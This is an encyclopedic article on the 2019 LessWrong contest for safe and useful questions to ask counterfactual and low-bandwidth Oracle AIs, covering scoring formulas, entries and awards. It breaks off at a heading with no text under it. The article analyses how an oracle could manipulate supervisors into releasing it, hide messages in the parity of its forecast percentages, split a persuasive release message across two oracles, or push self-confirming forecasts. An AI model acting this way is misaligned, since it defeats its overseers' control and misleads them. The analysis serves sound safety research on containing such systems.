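# The 2019 LessWrong contest for safe and useful questions to ask an Oracle AI

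## The contest, its rules and its prizes

An Oracle AI is an artificial intelligence confined so that it affects the world only by answering questions, and people decide what to do with the answers. The idea recurs in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep powerful AI systems from doing serious harm. It is appealing because a machine far better than people at prediction or research would be extremely useful, and confinement seems to prevent it from acting on its own plans.

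In the summer of 2019 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an Oracle AI. He announced the offer in *Contest: $1,000 for good questions to ask to an Oracle AI* (2019) on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI. A good question had to be both safe and useful, meaning that it had to get information out of the oracle without increasing risk. Entrants posted their questions as comments, and other readers criticized them in the replies.

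### Why confinement is not enough

An oracle affects the world through the people who read its answers. If it has any goal that depends on what happens after someone reads an answer, it has a reason to choose words for their effect rather than their truth. The crudest example is an oracle that persuades its supervisor to let it out. People have acted this out as a game, and the players in the oracle role persuaded their supervisors surprisingly often. These were informal experiments between humans, so they are weak evidence of how often a real system would succeed, but they give reason to doubt that a supervisor's resolve would reliably keep an oracle contained.

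Some questions make this likely. In the comments on Armstrong's *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), one commenter jokingly asked for the question whose answer would have the most influence on the future. The reply was a request for a recipe for superintelligent nanobots made from household items, with a note that the answer's rhetoric would keep the reader's guard down just long enough for them to publish it.

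A second problem can arise even if the oracle isn't trying to escape. Suppose it is rewarded for accurate forecasts that the public reads. A forecast that a bank will fail may start a run that ruins the bank, while a forecast that the bank is sound may come true by keeping depositors calm. Such predictions are self-confirming, meaning that they come true wholly or partly because people read them. A reward for accuracy gives the oracle no reason to prefer the harmless forecast, and the oracle may well favour whichever one influences readers most predictably.

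Armstrong was already working on this problem when he opened the contest. On 8 July 2019, Rohin Shah's Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, summarised a toy environment in which Armstrong had compared several kinds of oracle, including one that makes predictions without accounting for their effect on the world. For the contest, he took two designs from that work that he thought were among the safest available and asked what people could do with them.

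### The two permitted designs

A *counterfactual oracle* earns reward only in the rare cases where no human sees its answer. A random event, the erasure, determines when this happens. If erasure occurs, the system hides the answer and scores it automatically. Otherwise, people read the answer, but nothing they do in response can change the oracle's reward, so it gains nothing by manipulating them. However, the answer describes a world in which nobody read it, and Armstrong conceded that it might not mean anything real to people in a world where they did.

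A *low-bandwidth oracle* must choose its answer from a short list fixed in advance. A list of *n* answers carries at most log2(*n*) bits, so a choice among eight options carries at most three bits and a choice among a million about twenty. People read the answer and the oracle's reward depends on what follows, so self-confirming predictions remain possible. The short list prevents the oracle from composing an argument for its own release, but it can still pick the worst option.

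Both designs run in episodes of one question, one answer and one reward, and the oracle tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. Otherwise, it might give a worse answer in one episode to get an easier question in the next.

These restrictions rule out most of what a person would naturally want to do with an oracle, including having a long conversation to clarify what a question means. Armstrong showed how to work around them with the example of a funder who must choose among a million AI safety projects. With the low-bandwidth oracle, the funder asks it to name a team, picks a second team at random, and rewards the oracle if the named team appears to have done better after a year. With the counterfactual oracle, the funder commits beforehand that, if the answer is erased, they will pick two teams at random, fund both for a year and compare them. The oracle then names the team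 it expects to beat a random rival most consistently. In both versions, human judges compare the teams later and the oracle predicts their verdict, so the funder never has to define a good project.

### The terms

Armstrong offered $350 for the best question to a counterfactual oracle and $350 for the best question to a low-bandwidth one. He kept the remaining $300 to distribute as he saw fit among the entries that did not win, mainly for "innovative and interesting ideas that don't quite work". He also promised "exceptional rewards" to anyone who opened up a whole new category of useful questions, but did not name a sum.

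Each entry had to be a separate comment that began with the word "Submission" and named the design it was for. People could enter as often as they liked, though Armstrong reserved the right to delete spam. He asked entrants to explain too much rather than too little, since people tend to overestimate how clear they are to others. After seeing the first entries, he also required entrants to specify the length of the episode and how the outcome would be calculated. The contest stayed open until 31 August 2019 had ended everywhere in the world.

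Armstrong said less about how he would judge entries. Wei Dai, who became the most prolific of the identifiable entrants, asked in the thread what people should assume about how capable the oracle was, whether its training had reliably given it the intended goal, and whether other AIs of nearly the same ability already existed. He pointed out that, because there was only one prize for each design, an entrant could lose simply by relying on an assumption Armstrong found unlikely. Armstrong replied that the ideal entry would have huge benefits and complete safety under minimal assumptions, but that he expected a trade-off in practice and would not steer people toward any one area. He said a very effective idea that rested on strong assumptions might still win. Wei Dai also asked whether his first entry was at a disadvantage because the idea was not very novel, and Armstrong encouraged him to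 submit more.

### When the contest opened

The contest opened between the middle of June and 8 July 2019, although its post is dated 31 July. The Alignment Newsletter of 8 July listed the contest as its final item, with its title and Armstrong's name. On 17 June 2020, Armstrong wrote that he had posted the contest "almost a year ago", which, taken literally, means it opened after 17 June 2019. Someone may have republished the post on 31 July and reset its date, though this is a guess. The earlier opening matters a little for judging the entries, because people had at least 54 days to write them, rather than the month implied by the displayed date.

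The *August 2019 Newsletter* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, published on 6 August, listed the contest first among its updates and described Armstrong as a MIRI research associate.

On 25 August, Armstrong (2019) reminded readers of the deadline in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*. He wrote that some entries came from people who "clearly didn't understand how these types of Oracles worked", and asked entrants to check the details before submitting.

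Wei Dai replied by suggesting that this contest, and any later one like it, reserve some of the prize money for good comments. He argued that entrants already had a motive to criticise their rivals, but people who had not entered had no financial reason to point out a flaw in an entry, or a mistake in someone else's criticism, and the judge might miss the problem. He also thought it unfair for someone who contributed an important critique to receive nothing. Armstrong called the suggestion a good idea.

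### What people sent in

A hand count of the thread gives 73 questions and one objection, spread over 46 comments. It covers every comment that its writer labelled a submission and treats each separate question inside a comment as one entry. Some cases needed a decision:

- One entrant proposed using an oracle to recover lost bitcoin passwords and headed the comment "Suggestion". The count includes it because Armstrong accepted it, even though he noted that a password does not come from a small list of possible answers.
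- A second version of the same question, offered as a refinement, does not count separately.
- An entry on reducing the bandwidth of a query goes under the low-bandwidth oracle, though its writer did not name a design outright.
- The count leaves out Armstrong's own three sample entries, an idea that arrived after the deadline and questions that nobody marked as submissions, such as "What is good?".

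The table divides the entries by oracle according to what the entrants wrote. Its division by kind is a matter of judgement, and several entries could go in a neighbouring row.

| Kind of question | Counterfactual | Low-bandwidth | Both or all types | No oracle named | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of events | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Texts, messages and decisions that people would otherwise produce | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
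| Choices from a list, which people then act on and judge | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Answers that a program or a direct test can check | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Schemes for comparing, chaining or testing oracles | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Questions with no score that anyone could settle within the episode | 1 | 22 | 1 | 2 | 26 |
| **Total** | **25** | **42** | **4** | **2** | **73** |

Much of the low-bandwidth oracle's lead over the counterfactual oracle in the number of questions comes from a single comment. It listed twelve one-line questions, ranging from whether AI safety is solvable to how to win the prize. Armstrong replied that none of them could go to a low-bandwidth oracle, because none came with a list of answers, and that putting them to a counterfactual oracle with unrestricted output would be highly dangerous. Without those twelve, the low-bandwidth total falls to 30, against 25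 for the counterfactual oracle.

The bottom row of the table supports the complaint in Armstrong's reminder. More than a third of the questions offered the oracle no reward it could earn within the episode. The twelve one-liners also raise that figure, but 14 of the remaining 61 questions offered no such reward either. Their writers mostly treated the oracle as a wise and honest adviser they only had to ask. One asked for the best advice on creating friendly AI, in a limited number of characters. Another asked whether to release an AI that its makers already believed to be safe. A third, entering for all types of oracle, asked for a list of the questions people should ask.

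In the other entries, people who wrote for the counterfactual oracle mostly wanted long outputs, such as research posts, draft treaties or mathematical proofs. Those who wrote for the low-bandwidth oracle and specified a score mostly wanted help choosing where to look or what to fund. Wei Dai wrote eleven of the 73 questions, six for the counterfactual oracle and five for the low-bandwidth one.

The only objection came from the user cousin_it, who entered it under the label "Submission?" and argued that people should never use high-bandwidth counterfactual oracles, meaning those allowed to give long answers.

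### The awards

Armstrong announced the winners on 17 June 2020, nine and a half months after the deadline, and apologised for the delay. He identified most of them by their LessWrong usernames.

| Winner | Amount | What Armstrong gave the money for, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Wei Dai | $350, best question for a counterfactual oracle | Any one of several entries. The best ideas for this design had the oracle tell people what they would have achieved had they done some difficult work themselves, and Wei Dai's were the most useful of these. Armstrong also liked an idea of his for repeated use of an oracle. |
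| Wei Dai and William_S, jointly | $350, best question for a low-bandwidth oracle | Wei Dai's idea of using the oracle to predict crime, and William_S's idea of having it criticise plans. Armstrong gave no further reason. |
| cousin_it | $150 | Finding the "bucket chain" flaw, which arises when the forecast periods of several oracles overlap. |
| evhub | $50 | The idea of using oracles for iterated amplification, which means training a model to match a person who can consult that model on sub-questions. |
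| paulfchristiano | $50 | A useful critique of evhub's idea, which improved Armstrong's understanding of both paulfchristiano's approach and his own. |
| Gurkenglas | $25 | Using oracles to see how predictable history was. Armstrong found the idea fascinating and had no idea how to make it work precisely. |
| romeostevensit | $25 | A very thorough schema of the issues around oracles. |

Armstrong did not say how the joint winners should split their $350. An equal split would bring Wei Dai's total to $525, more than half of the prize money. The ranking was one person's judgement, mostly explained in a sentence or two, and nobody had an oracle to test the questions on. The awards are good evidence of what a specialist in these designs found useful or new in 2020, but much weaker evidence that the winning questions would be safe to ask.

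Armstrong had set aside $300 for interesting ideas that do not quite work, and $200 of it went to people who found flaws. He gave cousin_it $150, the largest award outside the two main prizes, for an argument against using a whole class of oracles. The award to paulfchristiano departed further from the announced terms, because Armstrong had promised this money to non-winning entries and paulfchristiano's critique was a series of replies beneath someone else's entry. Wei Dai had wanted the contest to pay for this sort of contribution, although Armstrong did not mention the suggestion when he announced the results.

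## How each oracle is scored, and what a question must specify

Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke worked out both designs in a 2017 paper, which the contest post referred entrants to for details. They argue that neither oracle will manipulate its users into releasing it, even under pessimistic assumptions, and that both still have an incentive to give helpful answers. The argument depends on how the oracle is rewarded, so an entry had to describe a scoring procedure as well as a question.

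### The counterfactual oracle's reward

Suppose people want to know a quantity F, such as the price of a share next month, and the oracle answers with a number o. Let E be the erasure, and let I_E equal 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle's reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

where S is a proper scoring rule, a way of scoring forecasts under which stating one's true expectation earns the most. A common choice is the squared error with a minus sign in front, S(F, o) = −(F − o)².

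When there is no erasure, R is zero whatever the oracle answered and whatever people did after reading it. The answer can therefore affect the expected reward only through the cases with an erasure:

expected reward = P(E) × (expected value of S(F, o) given E)

A random device decides whether the erasure happens. Its probability multiplies the prospects of every possible answer by the same factor, so it has no bearing on which answer is best. Under the squared error, the rest of the expression equals

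−Var(F | E) − (E(F | E) − o)²

where E(F | E) is the expected value of F given an erasure, and Var(F | E) is its variance, a measure of how widely F scatters around that value. The oracle cannot change the variance, because after an erasure nobody reads the answer and F does not depend on it. It can only shrink the squared gap, which vanishes when o = E(F | E). The best answer is thus an honest forecast for a world in which nobody reads it.

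Other scoring rules reward different forecasts. If the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the oracle's best answer is the median. For something like next year's earthquake damage in one town, the median may be close to zero while the expected value is large.

An ordinary oracle earns S(F, o) whether or not people read the answer, so F depends on o. It can close the gap by publishing a forecast that comes true because people read it, and reduce the variance by publishing whatever makes the world easier to predict. Warnings score especially badly, since a warning that people heed turns out to be wrong. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an oracle about future risks want its predictions to become self-negating prophecies. A counterfactual oracle loses no score when readers avert the disaster it forecast.

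The oracle must not be able to influence the random device, because if it could, it would have a reason to prevent erasures. Under the squared error, an episode with an erasure scores at most zero and usually less, while an episode without one always scores zero.

Timing matters too. According to a commenter on *Oracle paper*, the LessWrong post that announced the 2017 paper, if someone is going to read the answer, the episode ends before they read it. Otherwise, it continues until the outcome is known. Another reader objected that this assumes the AI will cooperate, and that many dangerous oracles would not be hindered at all. The reply was that people give the oracle its reward function, so in theory they can design it to stop at the end of the episode, and can train the oracle in episodes if it needs training. This answers the objection for an oracle that maximizes the reward it was given,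 but leaves open whether training would produce one.

Later work loosened the design in two ways. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked whether it needed a reward function or could use a simple sequence predictor, a system that only continues a series of data. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that a predictor would work and would keep the counterfactual feature. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only in the planning world, the model world in which the system works out its answer. Users therefore never lose an answer, but no real erasure ever tests a forecast.

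### A worked example of a self-confirming forecast

An invented example shows how far apart an honest forecast and a self-confirming one can be. Suppose publishing a profit forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A high forecast then raises profit and a low one reduces it, much as might happen in reality when lenders and customers react.

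If a company would earn 6 with no forecast published, the counterfactual oracle forecasts 6. If people read and publish that forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A self-confirming forecast o satisfies o = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o, so o = 10.5. The table lists the penalty for several forecasts under each scoring method.

| Published forecast | Profit after publication | Squared error if the score uses the published outcome | Squared error if the score uses the erased outcome, 6 |
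|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | 3.24 | 0 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | 1.17 | 3.24 |
| 9 | 9.6 | 0.36 | 9 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | 20.25 |
| 12 | 11.4 | 0.36 | 36 |

An ordinary oracle could end up forecasting 10.5 without planning to. Suppose its makers correct it after each round by replacing its last forecast with the profit that followed. The forecast would go from 6 to 7.8, then to 8.88, 9.53 and 9.92, and so on towards 10.5, with each correction removing 40% of the remaining distance. By the end, the forecast would match the profit, but both would be 75% above what the company would have earned without a forecast.

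Publishing the counterfactual forecast can make it wrong. If someone reads "6" and publishes it, the company will earn 30% more than the oracle forecast. A reader who knew the effect of publication could correct for it, but outside a toy problem hardly anyone would know it. So the forecast is most useful to people who can act on it without making it public.

### Asking again after an erasure

Asking a second oracle to replace an erased forecast would undo the design. If the second oracle forecasts 6 for the same company and people publish that, the company earns 7.8. The first oracle is scored against that result, so its best forecast was 7.8 from the start.

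The problem gets worse if each oracle's users turn to the other oracle after an erasure. Each oracle must then forecast a world in which people have published the other's answer. If erasures are rare and independent, the first oracle's best forecast is 4.2 plus 0.6 times the second's, and vice versa. Both equations hold only when both forecasts are 10.5, so the oracles reach the self-confirming value just by forecasting accurately, without making any deal.

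People therefore have to commit in advance not to pursue the question further until the episode is over. The commitment has to be credible, because the oracle forecasts what people will actually do. If it expects them to give in after a week and ask elsewhere, its forecast will include the effects of the other answer. *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, a later assessment of such designs, concludes that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, depending on the exact counterfactual, how the model represents it internally and how several oracles interact. It adds that the counterfactuals people have some idea how to implement are less safe than certain others that nobody knows how to implement.

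### The low-bandwidth oracle's list

The low-bandwidth oracle has no erasure, so F depends on o, as it does for an ordinary oracle. Its safety has to come from the answer list.

A short list of possible answers does not make a question safe if one of them is disastrous. One entrant wanted to ask this oracle whether to release an AI that its makers were convinced was aligned, which is a yes-or-no question with a one-bit answer. One commenter warned, "Don't let it control you with a single bit." Another, in *Contest*, objected that the entrant was treating the oracle as a friendly AI "with a bad output cable". There was no obvious way to reward correct judgements about friendliness, so the question might lead to the release of an unfriendly AI that merely met the reward criteria.

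Self-confirming answers remain possible, so it helps to choose questions on which they do little harm. On some questions, the answer that would be best if nobody heard it is still the best after people hear it. This is roughly true of asking which share will rise most, because people who hear the answer buy the share and push it up further. But if the question is which road will be quietest tonight, drivers who hear the answer will fill that road.

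This property makes the honest answer a good one for the oracle to give, but it doesn't rule out others. Suppose share A would rise by 10% and share B by 9%, and an announcement adds five percentage points to whichever share the oracle names. A would finish first with 15% if the oracle named it, and B would finish first with 14% if the oracle named B instead. An oracle whose reward depends only on the final ranking has no reason to prefer A. A reward proportional to the rise would favour A here. But it would favour B if B belonged to a small company whose price jumped by eight points when the oracle named it, because the score partly measures how strongly people react to the oracle.

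Two answers that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. Suppose people get five bits of a ten-bit answer from one oracle and five from another. Each oracle chooses from 32 items, and people can read all 64 and find nothing wrong with any of them. But they have still not checked the 1,024 possible combinations, one of which may be a message that persuades its reader to release both oracles. If people can judge the answers only once they have both halves, each oracle has a reason to supply its part of that message, because both would receive a much higher reward if released.

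Armstrong and O'Rorke's remedy is for people to check the first oracle's half of the answer, reward that oracle and shut it down before starting the second. The first oracle then gains nothing from what the combined answer does later. This works only when people can verify half an answer by itself, so the paper concludes that the best questions for low-bandwidth oracles break down into small parts that people can check one at a time.

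### Choosing one team in a million

In Armstrong's example of the funder with a million AI safety projects, the low-bandwidth oracle earns its reward if, after a year, judges prefer the team it named to a random rival. Its expected reward is the probability that the team beats a random rival, so it favors teams that win consistently, regardless of the margin. It would choose a team certain to do better than 70% of its rivals over one with a 10% chance of solving the whole problem and a 90% chance of producing nothing. A funder hoping for rare breakthroughs would have to base the reward on the margin of victory instead.

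No one can vet a million teams, and the team that best serves the oracle's purposes may be the one most skilled at impressing judges. Knowing which team the oracle chose may also sway the judges.

The counterfactual version, in which the funder compares two randomly drawn teams after an erasure, avoids the judges' bias but meets a different difficulty. The chance that the draw includes the team the oracle named is two in a million, so in nearly every erasure there is no result for that team. In a footnote to *Contest*, Armstrong writes that a counterfactual oracle can answer conditional questions of this kind, and refers to the paper for details. The reward needs a second condition:

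R = I_E · I_C · S(F, o)

Here I_C equals 1 if some condition C holds and 0 otherwise. By the same reasoning as before, the oracle's best forecast of a quantity is E(F | E and C), its expected value if nobody reads the answer and C holds. For the funder, C is the event that the draw includes the named team, and S is 1 if that team wins the comparison and 0 if it loses. The expected reward for naming team A is then

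P(E) × 2/1,000,000 × P(A beats a random rival)

If the draw is fair, the first two factors are the same for every team, so the oracle names the team most likely to win. If the funder tended to draw well-known teams, the oracle would have a reason to name one simply because it was more likely to be in the comparison. Random choice also matters when the oracle forecasts a quantity. If people funded only the teams they already thought promising, the forecast for a funded team would reflect both the effect of the money and whatever made the team seem promising. The condition C must also hold sometimes, because if it never does, every answer earns zero and the oracle has no reason to give a sensible one.

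The small size of these factors makes no difference to an oracle that calculates its expected reward, but it does matter in training. If erasures happened once in a thousand episodes, the named team would reach a comparison about once in 500 million episodes.

One entrant extended the trick to every question with an answer list. After an erasure, people try a random item from the list, and the oracle earns that item's score if it had named the same item. The entrant set the reward for a mismatch at minus infinity, but any answer might fail to match, so every answer has an expected reward of minus infinity and none is better than another. Setting the reward for a mismatch at zero fixes this.

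### What an entry had to state

The rule Armstrong added after seeing the first entries follows from these formulas. Entrants had to decide how long each episode lasts, which determines when people measure F, and how to calculate the outcome, which determines S. The oracle runs once per episode, and other oracles generally can't work on the same problem, since their answers could affect F. Anyone who wanted to use several had to explain why this would work. According to a later reply in the thread, someone who understood the setup and was careful might manage it.

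The rule also requires the oracle to receive its reward by the end of the episode, so people have to estimate the outcome with what they know by then. This limits what anyone can ask, because an oracle rewarded after a year for the best research direction will look for the one that seems best to the judges at that point.

Armstrong posted three sample entries and vouched only for their format. The one for the counterfactual oracle, which could be run exactly as written, asks for Google's share price in a month. If the answer is erased before anyone sees it, the loss, which the oracle tries to keep small, is the squared difference between the predicted and actual prices. In that case, the programmers will not repeat the question for a month, "neither to this Oracle nor to any other".

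The sample questions for the low-bandwidth oracle are less precise. In one, the oracle chooses which of a thousand companies (about ten bits) will gain the most in percentage terms over the week, but the companies are ranked at the end of the month. An actual contest entry would have had to specify which period counted. The programmer invests in the chosen company discreetly to keep the oracle's influence on the price small.

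In the other sample, Armstrong asks which of his friends will surprise him most in the next two weeks, and he decides the correct answer himself at the end. The loss is 0 for the right friend and 1 for a wrong one. He never defines "surprise", partly because he wants to find out what he means by it. He adds that he has too few friends for the answer to carry more than about three bits of information, so the oracle has little power to shape his understanding of the word. The rule therefore doesn't require a question to define its terms, as long as someone will decide the correct answer before the episode ends.

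The table sets the Google sample beside four entries that did not meet the rule.

| Entry | Possible answers | End of the episode | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's share price (Armstrong's sample) | Any price | After one month | Squared difference from the actual price |
| "What is good?" | Any text | Not stated | None |
| Which questions people should ask the oracle | Any ordered list of questions | Not stated | None |
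| The most likely solution to the Fermi paradox | A short list of hypotheses | Not stated | Fit with whatever people observe later |
| Useful advice, in return for a later reward | Text up to a set length | Not stated | A reward once humanity is powerful enough to pay safely |

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilisations when the universe seems to have room for so many. The entrant supplied a list of possible explanations, but the score was the weak point. A false answer would supposedly fit the evidence less and less well over time, but the entrant set no date for checking this. The reply referred the entrant to the new rule.

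### What a question leaves out

A comment by the user romeostevensit describes a question as a schema with a blank, which the answerer fills in after working out what the question means. The comment was not an entry, but Armstrong gave it a small award in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*. Most questions people ask each other do not specify their subject or the range of acceptable answers, because the answerer can infer these from shared context. The oracles in the contest have no reason to make such inferences charitably. They fill the blank with whatever scores best, so the entrant has to write the missing context into the answer list and the score.

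The comment sorts questions by the kind of search they require. Some ask for particulars, such as who, where or when, and others ask for causes, effects, better questions or the constant features of a system. It then suggests two uses for a mysteriously powerful answerer. The first is to find the best points in a search space too large for people to explore, such as the experiments that would most easily overturn a major scientific claim. The second is to describe a space that people don't know how to define, such as human values. The low-bandwidth oracle can help only with searches of a known space, because someone has to write the list of answers before it can choose one. Armstrong's examples of teams, companies and friends are all lists of this kind.

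The comment also asks how anyone would find out that a question was malformed. A human expert can reply that the question makes no sense and suggest a better one. A low-bandwidth oracle can give that reply only if it is on its list of allowed answers, and a counterfactual oracle only if the reply would earn a good score after an erasure.

Much of the rest consists of unanswered prompts. It notes that for some problems candidates are easy to generate and hard to check, while for others the reverse holds. It also raises the possibility that an answer could lead a person, step by step, into running arbitrary code. One possible test is to take one person through the steps in order and another through the same steps in scrambled order, and see whether the results differ. These notes name several things that entrants overlooked, though they do not amount to a theory of questions.

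### Entries that relied on the oracle's goodwill

The entrant who proposed "What is good?" hoped that making the nature of good the AI's highest goal would keep it on course as it improved itself. A commenter replied that people have to tell the AI how to measure how well it has done, and that scoring a definition of "good" requires already having one. The entrant could have followed the sample about surprising friends and named a panel to judge the answer, but the oracle would then have answered the different question of which definition the panel would prefer.

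Another newcomer to the thread wondered whether either oracle could explain how it would find out how important coffee is to the American economy. A commenter showed how to make this a workable question for the counterfactual oracle by asking it for an essay on the subject. After an erasure, an expert would write the best essay they can, and the oracle would be scored on how similar its essay is to the expert's. The commenter added that this yields only human-level performance, since the standard is an essay written by a human.

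The entry that asked which questions people should ask argued that only the oracle knows what it knows, so it is best placed to choose, and that any other question assumes people know better. One reply pointed out that the low-bandwidth oracle would need a list of options, and that nobody could reward the counterfactual oracle's answer without seeing it. Another reply warned that a hostile oracle could use its list of questions to steer people towards actions that leave them more exposed later, which a better score might not prevent. Episodes are meant to stop an oracle from influencing what it is asked next, but this entry would have allowed that influence.

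Some entrants proposed rewarding the oracle later. In one entry for the counterfactual oracle, people would turn it off after it wrote its advice, then either read the advice or store it unread, with fixed probabilities. They would promise to reward the oracle once they were powerful enough that it could no longer harm them, provided that its advice would have been extremely useful.

A more elaborate version, for the low-bandwidth oracle, involved a spaceship launched ten years earlier. People would send a copy of the oracle to the ship, which would then destroy its own ability to communicate or change course. They would delete all other copies and use drugs to damage the memories of the oracle's main developers. They would read the advice only after a developer who was already terminally ill had died and been cremated. If the advice helped, and people had since built a friendly AI far more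 powerful than the oracle or become that powerful themselves, they would find the ship and give the oracle resources in proportion to its help. The entrant hoped the oracle would expect no resources from an unfriendly AI and would therefore give advice that led to a friendly one.

An oracle of either permitted design would ignore the offer of resources on a distant spaceship, because its only goal is reward in the current episode. An oracle that did pursue those resources would have the kind of long-term goal that the episodes are supposed to exclude, and its advice would be much less trustworthy.

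The same difficulty affects an entry that proposed asking only questions whose correct answers would benefit both humanity and the oracle, such as how to stop an alien civilisation from destroying the planet. The entrant reasoned that the oracle would probably not want to be destroyed, whatever its other goals. But an episodic oracle gains nothing from surviving after it receives its reward, so a threat that comes after the episode ends gives it no reason to answer well.

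## Forecasts of events

Requests for forecasts fitted the contest's rules more easily than most questions, because a forecast can be scored against the actual outcome, such as a share's closing price or whether an earthquake happened. Nobody has to judge afterwards whether the oracle gave wise advice. The weaknesses of forecasts come mainly from what people do with them, and from events that prevent anyone from scoring them.

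### Lists of questions and the Brier score

One entrant in *Contest* proposed using questions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. A counterfactual oracle would predict the answer to every Metaculus question due to be resolved before a certain date. After an erasure, its reward would be the points those predictions would have earned if entered on Metaculus on the day the oracle was asked.

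A single erasure can cover the whole list. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, give the reward for *m* questions in one episode as

R = I_E · (S(F1, o1) + S(F2, o2) + … + S(Fm, om))

Each term depends on only one answer, so the oracle cannot improve one score by distorting another forecast. This requires a proper scoring rule, and the entrant did not say whether Metaculus points were one. A prize for finishing first, for example, would not be, because a risky forecast can have a better chance of winning than an honest one.

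Another entrant had been a forecaster in the Good Judgment Project, a research project that measured how well volunteers could predict world events. They proposed a list of yes-or-no questions and did specify the scoring rule, the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged over all the questions. Lower is better, and a forecaster who answers 50% every time scores 0.25.

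When an event has a true probability of 70%, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% raises the expected score to 0.25, and saying 100% raises it to 0.30.

After an erasure, people would see the questions but not the oracle's probabilities. They would wait for the deadlines, settle each question by hand, then uncover the probabilities and calculate the score. This last step is a weakness because people read the answers before they give the reward. Moving a forecast one percentage point away from the true probability adds only 0.0001 to its expected Brier score, so the oracle could make each percentage odd or even with almost no loss of reward. With 400 questions, it could encode 400 bits, or about 50 characters of text addressed to the person calculating its reward. A program that calculates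 the score without showing anyone the probabilities removes this weakness.

For questions with more than two outcomes, Armstrong and O'Rourke let the oracle name one outcome and state its probability, o. The reward can be 2o − o² if that outcome happens and −o² if it doesn't. If the outcome's true probability is q, the expected reward is 2oq − o², which is highest when o = q and then equals q². In an election where three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, naming the favourite with its true probability earns 0.25 on average, compared with 0.09 and 0.04 for the others. The oracle therefore names the most likely winner and gives an honest probability.

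AI systems have become good at forecasting events since the contest. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101 for the best language model it tested and 0.081 for superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* judged the best systems roughly level with superforecasters. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. In September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. These systems are language models that read news and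 data, not oracles that earn reward only after an erasure.

### The treaty that lasted two days

The entrant who proposed the Brier score also described how a question can go wrong. In the Good Judgment Project, forecasters had to forecast whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Most gave a low probability because they assumed that lasting peace was unlikely. The countries signed a treaty that broke down two days later, and these forecasters lost points.

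An oracle that foresaw all this would have given a high probability, which would have been correct but would have misled anyone who took a treaty to mean peace. The entrant also saw a problem with vaguer questions. If people ask whether a country will be "safe" in whatever sense they have in mind, the oracle has to predict what they will later think the word means, which may be somewhat useful but is not what they wanted to know.

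People can reduce the problem by asking two narrow questions, such as whether the countries will sign a treaty by June and whether both will still be observing it a year later. People would learn much more from answers of 60% and 5% than from either figure alone. But somebody has to think of the second question beforehand, and forecasters had failed to consider outcomes like a short-lived treaty.

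Armstrong and O'Rourke limit the counterfactual oracle to questions that people can specify fully and settle after an erasure, such as whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if people test the treatment when an erasure occurs, because otherwise there is no result to compare it with.

### Market prices

One entrant proposed asking a low-bandwidth oracle to choose the future price of a share, a commodity or a sports bet from a list of plausible prices. The episode would last until people could check the price. Ideally, the oracle would give a probability for every price on the list, which would be more informative but require a much longer message. Choosing one of 32 prices takes five bits, while dividing 100 percentage points among them takes about 100 bits.

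Trades based on an oracle's answer can help make it come true. A commenter discussing another entry warned that an AI that predicts the stock market might cause a crash just to earn something. Users could leave crash prices off the list of possible answers, but then the oracle could not warn them of a crash that was coming anyway.

Armstrong's sample question about Google's share price avoids this by using the counterfactual oracle. He wrote that the answer would "demonstrate the true value of Google" and could eventually remove noise from the stock market. That seems optimistic, because an accurate forecast of the share price would include any mispricing by traders.

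Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the counterfactual design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 if nobody read the forecast, and publication changed them by the rule in the earlier worked example. The network learned only from episodes with an erasure, and its error in those episodes fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts stayed above zero because publication raised profits by 30%. Under that rule, a perfectly trained network would have a mean squared error of about 19 on published forecasts, a typical miss of more than 4. The experiment shows that a simple learner can acquire the intended behaviour, but the researchers chose the effect of publication themselves, so it does not show how inaccurate such forecasts would be in a real market.

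A trader who keeps the forecast private can use it for longer, though eventually their own trades may move prices enough to make it inaccurate. The entrant sandfort proposed a second counterfactual oracle to predict when this would happen. The first oracle would forecast a series of prices, and the second would choose a time to alert the trader. If the alert was erased, the trader would keep trading until the end of the episode and then enter the time at which their trades had made the remaining forecasts too inaccurate to use. The second oracle's loss would be the squared difference between that time and the one it had chosen. If the alert was not erased, the trader would discard the remaining forecasts when it arrived.

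The scheme works better with the delay than with a warning at the start. The trader learns only at the end of the episode whether an erasure has happened, so until the alert they behave as they would have in the erased world. The second oracle's prediction therefore still applies when they receive it.

### The votes of a citizens' assembly

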